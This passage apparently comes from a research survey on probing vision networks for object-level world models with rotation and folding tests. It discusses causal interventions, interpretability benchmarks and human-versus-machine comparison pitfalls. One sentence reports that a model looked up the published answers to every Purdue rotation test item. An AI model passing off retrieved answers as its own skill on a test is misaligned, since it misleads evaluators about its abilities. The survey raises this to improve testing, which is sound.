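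The training test would also work for folding. A punch leaves holes in the same places whether the sheet is folded right over left and then top over bottom, or in the opposite order. If a network that keeps track of the paper learns a new label from examples folded in one order, it should apply that label to examples folded in the other, provided the label depends only on where the holes are.

### Interventions on objects and motion

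Li and colleagues altered the activity in DINOv2-Large that seems to group an image into objects. Their readout uses part of this activity to judge whether two patches lie on the same object. When they shuffled that part among the patches, the network's score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2 percent. When they instead mixed in the correct average for each object, the score rose to 37.0 percent.

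The rise is useful evidence because general damage would not improve the outlines. But Li and colleagues say they have not established that grouping causes better performance on such tasks, and Singal lists a causal account as future work. A researcher could test for a causal role with the folded card by giving one panel the grouping activity of a different card and checking whether the network then outlines the two panels separately.

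For motion, Joseph and colleagues blocked attention in the middle layers of a video encoder between patches close together in time. A readout's accuracy at telling possible from impossible videos fell from 78 to 52 percent, close to chance, while accuracy at classifying still images fell only from 34 to 30 percent.

They also tried to change a ball's apparent direction of motion. Changing the activity along one readout direction left the decoded motion more than 80 degrees from the target on average. Changing it along all of the dozens of readout directions they had found brought the error below half a degree. A fold angle might also be spread across many directions, so a failed exchange along one of them would not show that the network doesn't use the fold.

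In those motion experiments a readout also judged whether the change had worked, which can make success automatic. Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, trained a linear readout to detect impossible videos in layer 5 of VideoMAE. It computes a score $s = w^{\top}h + b$, and the intervention adds $\alpha w/\lVert w \rVert$ to the activity. The new score is

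$$w^{\top}\left(h + \alpha\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}\right) + b = s + \alpha\lVert w \rVert$$

so a large enough $\alpha$ is bound to make the readout label every video impossible. That is what Alam found. Changes to layers 6 to 11 had no effect, which Alam takes as a sign that the physics is located earlier, but no change to a later layer could affect a readout at layer 5.

A better test would examine the network's own output. The decoder that VideoMAE used in training to fill in missing parts of videos can turn altered activity back into pixels. If a researcher changed the fold angle recorded in the activity from 30 to 90 degrees, the decoder's output should show the card folded at 90 degrees with its print unchanged. *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (2026) cites work in which edits along readout directions changed the predictions of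 learned simulators.

The network's output must also respond to the real difference between the inputs. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) tested nine models that generate a video from a picture. When the experimenters changed the physical scene, the videos rarely changed in the right way, and some hardly changed at all. If a model produces the same video for folded and cut sheets, exchanging the model's activity between the two inputs can't reveal much.

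### Trying the method on networks with known contents

Even a well-controlled intervention can give a wrong result, and in an ordinary network nobody knows the correct answer to check it against. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit (the set of connected parts that carries out a task) for a real transformer. However, researchers can build networks whose circuits they know and test their methods on those.

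*InterpBench* (2024) is a collection of such networks. One tool turns a short program directly into a network's weights, but the result looks very unlike a trained network. *InterpBench* therefore trains a second network to carry out the same program in the same parts, swapping activity during training to keep each part to its assigned job. The second network's weights look much more natural.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tried three circuit-finding methods on 16 of these networks. Missed connections made up 72 to 81 percent of the methods' errors, and the methods reported an average of 0.44 to 0.85 false connections per network. For these methods, finding a connection is therefore better evidence than failing to find one. The networks run small text-like programs, though, so the error rates may not carry over to vision.

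Untrained networks provide another check, because they have learned nothing. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) searched untrained language models for parts that, when exchanged, would produce the answer predicted by a given procedure. With a flexible enough search, the exchanges gave the predicted answer 100 percent of the time on a task about who receives an object in a sentence, so the search, rather than the models, had supplied the procedure. With only linear searches allowed, the score came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. It is therefore safer to keep the search for fold directions linear and to run the same search on an untrained network.

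For cards, a researcher could train 20 networks to store the position of every point on the paper and use it to answer questions. Another 20 could learn to answer equally well from a shortcut, such as a colour that always appears with the right answer. Khazoum and colleagues' rotation network could be another case, since its middle stage stores a rigid shape by design. Whoever applies the interpretability method should not know which network is which.

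Suppose the method reports an object-level world model in 16 of the 20 networks that have one and in 6 of the 20 that don't. (These numbers are invented.) If both kinds are equally common, the probability that a positive report is right is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = 0.73$$

The answer depends heavily on how common such networks are.

| Networks that have an object-level world model | Positive reports that are right | Negative reports that are right |
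|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 78% |
| 20% | 40% | 93% |
| 10% | 23% | 97% |

If only one network in ten has an object-level world model, most positive reports are wrong, even though the method detects 80 percent of the networks that have one. Nobody knows what share of current vision models do.

Testing twenty networks of each kind also gives only a rough estimate of the error rates. With 6 false reports out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 52 percent. That uncertainty alone means the 73 percent figure could be between about 60 and 85 percent.

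Requiring two tests to agree would help if their errors were independent. Two methods with these error rates would then both give a positive result for 64 percent of the networks that have a model and 9 percent of those that don't. If both kinds of network were equally common, a joint positive result would be right 88 percent of the time. But a readout and an exchange that use the same directions will probably share some errors, so the researcher should measure how often both are wrong about the same network among the 40.

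## Where human tests mislead when given to networks

Psychologists designed rotation and folding tests for people and interpret the scores using facts about people, such as how long a hard item takes them and how rarely they have seen a drawing of ten joined cubes. Some of these facts don't hold for networks, so a network's score can mean something different from the same score by a person.

### Response time

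Shepard and Metzler's main evidence for mental rotation was response time, which rose with the angle between the two objects while errors stayed rare. A vision encoder has no direct equivalent, because each image passes through the same layers once and takes the same time to process whether the object has turned 10 degrees or 170.

Researchers often compare accuracy instead of response time, but people's response times can change while their accuracy stays nearly the same. In a rotation task described in *Varieties of imagery and perception*, people averaged 2,439 milliseconds on 90-degree turns and 2,628 on 135-degree turns, a difference at the edge of statistical reliability. Their error rates were 10 and 9 percent. People can spend longer on a harder item, but a network that makes a single pass can't, so any extra difficulty has to appear as errors. If its accuracy drops over a range of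 angles where people's stays level, the cause may be the fixed amount of computation rather than the way it represents the object.

Several quantities could replace response time when the test is given to a network. Bonnen and colleagues used VGGT's solution layers. Other options are the number of turns in Khazoum and colleagues' network and the length of a vision-language model's written reasoning. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes an experimental language model that refines its internal state repeatedly before it answers. On one sentence-completion item, it favoured the wrong word after a few rounds and the right one after more. A vision network with a similar loop would allow a fairly natural test of whether larger rotations need more rounds.

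The researcher should pick one of these measures before seeing the results. With four independent candidates and the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance that at least one matches human response times by accident is $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19 percent. Another option is to limit how much time people have for each item. Yildirim and colleagues gave some participants only one second, which makes human accuracy easier to compare with that of a single pass through the network.

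### Accuracy that falls with the angle

A network's accuracy can fall steadily as the angle between two views grows, even if the network performs no internal rotation. In *Re-assessing the evidence for mental rotation abilities in children using computational models*, Aubret and Triesch (2025) trained a network on 219,188 videos in which the camera circles a real object, teaching it to give similar embeddings to neighbouring views. They then showed it single views of block figures like Shepard and Metzler's, and compared each view's embedding with those of rotated views of the same figure and its mirror image.

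The procedure only compares two embeddings. The share of trials on which it rated the correct figure as more similar fell almost linearly as the angle of rotation grew, with a correlation of −0.96. It worked for rotations of less than about 50 degrees, but for large rotations it tended to rate the mirror image as more similar.

In a related experiment, comparing raw pixels gave a similar trend, and Aubret and Triesch suggest that a figure may look about as large from the front as its mirror image does from behind. The geometry supports this. Suppose a distant camera is level with the figure, and $z$ is depth. A half turn about the vertical axis moves each point from $(x, y, z)$ to $(-x, y, -z)$, which flips the outline from left to right. The mirror image starts out flipped, so the same turn moves its points from $(-x, y, z)$ to $(x, y, -z)$ and restores the original outline. A network that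 compares outlines will therefore always choose the mirror image at 180 degrees.

Scores well below chance at large angles are a warning sign that a network may not be rotating the objects, because a network that rotated them badly should drop to chance and stay there. Running a simple comparison of pixels and outlines on the same items would show how much of the decline in scores with angle that comparison can reproduce.

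Better evidence of rotation would show the object passing through the angles in between. Khazoum and colleagues describe a 1976 experiment in which Cooper asked people to imagine a flat shape turning at a set speed, then showed them a test shape partway through. People answered quickly if the test shape appeared at the angle their imagined shape should have reached, and more slowly the further it was from that angle. In a network, a researcher could read out the object's angle at every layer and check whether it moves gradually towards the second object's angle. The circle that Mason and colleagues found in DINOv2 is weaker evidence because it shows only that one layer records the angle.

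### Serial processing in people and models

In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (September 2025), Budny, Ghods and colleagues used human response times to test whether vision-language models fall behind on pictures that people work through step by step. If so, models should do worst on the items that take people longest.

The rotation test used 26 letters at 36 angles, with 3,744 pairs in the full set. Each pair showed either the same letter twice or a letter and its mirror image, so guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time. The hard pairs in the table had angles between 90 and 270 degrees.

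| | All pairs | 100 hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| People | 79.6% | 75.2% |
| Four models, direct answers | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| The same models, written reasoning | 56.9% | 47.3% |
| Three models trained to reason | 58.1% | 48.4% |
| o3 with image tools | | 88.8% |

For angles up to 90 degrees, the models' accuracy fell as people's response times rose, with a correlation of −0.88. In a second task, finding the odd one out among six geometric figures, the correlation across 37 concepts was −0.73.

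The rotation correlation is consistent with serial processing, but it is based on only about ten angles, and almost any two quantities that change steadily with the angle will correlate strongly. Aubret and Triesch's network would probably have produced a similar correlation just by comparing views.

The result with tools is stronger evidence because it comes from changing what the model could do. o3 was one of three reasoning models that averaged 48.4 percent on the hard pairs. When it could crop and rotate the pictures, it scored 88.8 percent, which is higher than people scored. But a program did the rotating, so this score doesn't show whether the network can rotate objects internally. An ordinary image tool also can't turn a block figure in depth or fold a photographed card.

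The human score that networks are compared with also depends on how much practice people had and how fast they had to answer. Budny and colleagues' participants got about a fifth of the letters wrong after at most 50 trials, while Shepard and Metzler's eight adults had an error rate of 3.2 percent over 1,600 pairs of harder shapes.

The models in this study are also old, so the scores in the table should not be used to judge current models. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0, level with people, on a different set of two-dimensional spatial reasoning questions.

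In Budny and colleagues' counting task, models trained to reason scored 99.7 percent when the shapes were separate and had different colours, but 43.9 percent when the shapes overlapped and shared one colour. Distinct colours let a model refer to each shape in words. Colouring each panel of a folding-test card differently might likewise turn a visual problem into a verbal one, so researchers should test cards with and without such colours.

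### Unfamiliar pictures and unequal practice

Shepard and Metzler's block figures were unfamiliar to their participants too, but people can usually understand a line drawing of a solid object without practice. A network trained on photographs may fail a rotation test because it can't interpret the drawing. Aubret and Triesch suspect that the design of the block figures contributed to their network's difficulty, since the network had learned from common objects.

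Newer networks recognize distorted images better than older ones did. *LAION-C* (2025) tested people and networks on pictures broken into mosaics, covered in lines or otherwise distorted, and the best networks matched or slightly beat the best people. But naming a distorted object is easier than telling a block figure from its mirror image, so a network that does well on the first task may still fail the second.

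The simplest check is to include items with no rotation or fold. If a network can't tell a figure from its mirror image when both face the same way, it has a problem with the picture or the task. The researcher can also render the same cards as photographs and as line drawings. Suppose that with photographs a network scores 90 percent on rotation and 75 percent on folding, and with drawings it scores 75 and 60. Both scores are 15 points lower with drawings, so the gap between rotation and folding doesn't depend on the style.

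People also usually receive instructions and practice before a test. Millière and Rathkopf describe a case in which language models seemed worse than people at sentences with nested clauses, but the people had received training and feedback while the models got no examples. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. A fair card test should give people and models the same worked examples, using cards that don't appear in the test.

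### Published test items

Psychologists can usually assume that participants haven't seen a test's answers, but that assumption is unsafe for a model trained on much of the internet. The model may have learned published answers in training, or it may look them up, as GPT-5.6 did for every question on the Purdue rotation test. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) warns that judging systems by their outputs alone can make retrieval look like the skill that people use.

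A model may have seen published test items in training, so testers should write new items to the same design and compare the scores. If a model gets 27 of 30 published items right and 18 of 30 new ones, the gap is 30 percentage points, nearly three times its standard error of 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the new items may just be harder, so people should take both sets to check whether they are equally difficult. Rendered cards make this easy, because the software can produce new shapes for every test.

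### Correlations between skills

In Bennett-Pierre and colleagues' study, rotation and folding scores correlated at .53 across people, who share the same basic brain structure and much the same early experience. Models differ in architecture and training data, and a developer can improve one skill without changing the others.

In an extreme case from Budny and colleagues' results, o3 with image tools beat people on the hard rotation pairs, but it counted eight overlapping shapes of one colour correctly only 10 percent of the time, compared with 73.5 percent for people. Its rotation score would have been a poor guide to how well it counted.

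Correlations across models can also be misleadingly high, because large models tend to be better at most things. Suppose two small models score 50 and 60 percent on rotation, and 60 and 50 on folding. Two large ones score 80 and 90 on rotation, and 90 and 80 on folding. Across all four models, the correlation between the two tests is .80, yet within each size the model that is better at rotation is worse at folding.

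It is better to compare models of similar size, or to repeat Wright and colleagues' training experiment on a network. A researcher could train one copy of the network on rotation, train another for the same amount on an unrelated task, and test both on folding. The second copy would be the comparison group that the human study lacked.

### How people actually solve the items

Even in people, a correct answer doesn't show that the test-taker mentally rotated or folded anything. On a punched-hole item with a single fold, for example, they can reject every drawing with the wrong number of holes, then every drawing whose holes aren't symmetrical about the crease, and may have only one left.

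The clearest evidence that people can solve rotation tests without picturing the object comes from people with aphantasia, who report little or no voluntary visual imagery. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* describes several studies in which they were at least as accurate as other people on mental rotation, though often slower. One patient reported using a sense of space and movement instead of a picture.

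*Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* describes MX, a man who suddenly lost the ability to picture his wife's face. On a rotation test, he was as accurate as ten control participants matched for age and occupation. The controls' response times rose with the angle of rotation, as usual, except for a drop at 180 degrees, while MX's rose up to 40 degrees and then stayed essentially flat until 160. MX said he had compared the angles between the objects, which took longer overall but depended little on how far they had turned.

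Accuracy alone could not have distinguished MX from the controls, and it can't distinguish two networks whose methods differ just as much. Harder items might reveal the difference. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* describes a person with aphantasia who matched other people on a memory task thought to need imagery, but did worse when it required high precision. It also discusses a study suggesting that some people with aphantasia may form images without being aware of them, so reports about imagery aren't conclusive either.

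For the cards, a researcher could make the wrong joint harder to detect by gradually reducing its error from a centimetre to a millimetre. A network that works by a rough rule should fail sooner as the error shrinks than one that stores exact positions. Researchers should also keep each person's results separate, because an average of people who rotate and people who compare angles may describe neither group.

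### Unfair failures and misleading successes

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that researchers were too quick to infer deep differences between humans and machines from machines' failures. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does on a given occasion. Infants drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they show some knowledge of it by staring longer at an object that floats without support.

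Firestone proposed three ways to make comparisons fairer:

- Give machines human limits. Images altered to fool networks usually look unchanged to people. When the alterations had to fool networks fitted with a simulated retina, they also fooled people who saw them briefly.
- Give people the machine's limits. Networks labelled some patterns of noise as, for example, a crossword puzzle. People who had to choose from the same kind of labels agreed with the networks more often than chance.
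- Adapt the task to each. People recognise an object in a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a certain point, when they abruptly fail. Networks had seemed to decline gradually, but Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, found the same abrupt failure with patches chosen for the network.

A wrong card that people find hard to reject may be easy for a network to reject, so people and networks may need different sets of wrong cards.

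Fair tests can also confirm a difference between people and networks. Firestone cited nine image networks that scored at or near chance when judging whether two simple shapes were the same. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. Firestone counted this as a real gap in those networks. Later networks may not share it, since VGGT matched objects across views about as well as people do.

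Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) warned in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* that a network can predict human errors and brain activity well without working the way human vision does. Many researchers had called networks the best models of human vision because of such predictions. A digital clock can likewise predict the time shown on a mechanical one perfectly, though the two work in completely different ways.

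In one experiment that Bowers and colleagues describe, networks learned to classify photographs using a few added pixels that went with each category. For some positions of those pixels, the networks' activity resembled recordings from monkeys' brains as closely as the activity of a network trained on natural photographs did. Bowers and colleagues also looked at error consistency, which measures whether two observers fail on the same images more often than their accuracies would predict. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. On pictures reduced to edges, the ten networks that led a popular ranking of brain-like models scored .17 when compared with people.

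The proposed remedy is a controlled experiment that changes one feature of the image and checks whether people and networks respond alike. Matched rotation and folding pairs use this design. The two papers can be reconciled, since the same network can fail one test despite having the ability it measures and pass another by using a shortcut.

In one reply, Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defended networks as a general framework for psychology that can cover both human cognition broadly and individual findings. Later evidence has mostly supported Bowers and colleagues on how closely networks resemble people. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) compared hundreds of networks with recordings from monkeys' visual areas. The match improved with accuracy until networks reached about 70 percent on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled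 photographs, and then declined. A 2023 network outperformed people but fitted the recordings no better than a small network from 2019.

*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) discusses a network that seemed to classify images as people do until experimenters rearranged the parts, for example by moving the upper part below the other. People changed their answers, but the network didn't. The two-panel cards test for this insensitivity to arrangement, because they differ only in the position of the joint.

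Firestone's view has also gained support, mainly from work on language models. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) collects cases in which a task's extra demands hid what a model could do. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a model that can't answer a question in the required format but assigns the right answer a higher probability than a wrong one. In a folding test, researchers could likewise compare the probabilities of the possible answers before counting a badly formatted reply as a failure.

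### Representing objects in an unhuman way

Whether a network represents objects is a separate question from whether it sees as people do. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) points out that computer vision need not copy every aspect of human vision, such as people's failure to notice a gorilla in the room while they are attending to something else.

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing an ability because it works differently from the human one. In their example, a network that had memorised a huge table of sums could not really add, but one that had learned a general method could, even if no person added that way.

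A network could handle the cards in an unhuman way, by storing the distance along the surface between every pair of points. With 100 points on the card, there are $100 \times 99 / 2 = 4{,}950$ pairs, and neither rotation nor folding changes these distances. The mirror-image card has the same distances, so to tell the two cards apart, the network would also need to record whether three particular points on one panel run clockwise or anticlockwise on the printed side.

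Such a network would do equally well at every angle as long as it could identify the points. People's errors and response times would vary with the angle, so a benchmark of human likeness would rank this network below one that did worse on large folds, even though this network represented the object's identity well.

Some methods that differ from people's are only shortcuts. Linsley and colleagues found that accurate networks often relied on backgrounds and watermarks. They also trained networks to use the parts of an image that people consider important, which made the networks more human-like, so developers can train for human-likeness separately. To tell a general method from a shortcut, a researcher would test the network on new cards, creases and backgrounds, and would not need people's scores.

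The list of distances doesn't include the card's position or how far it has opened. A network that represented only these distances could therefore recognise the card after any fold, but it couldn't predict where a moving panel would go next.
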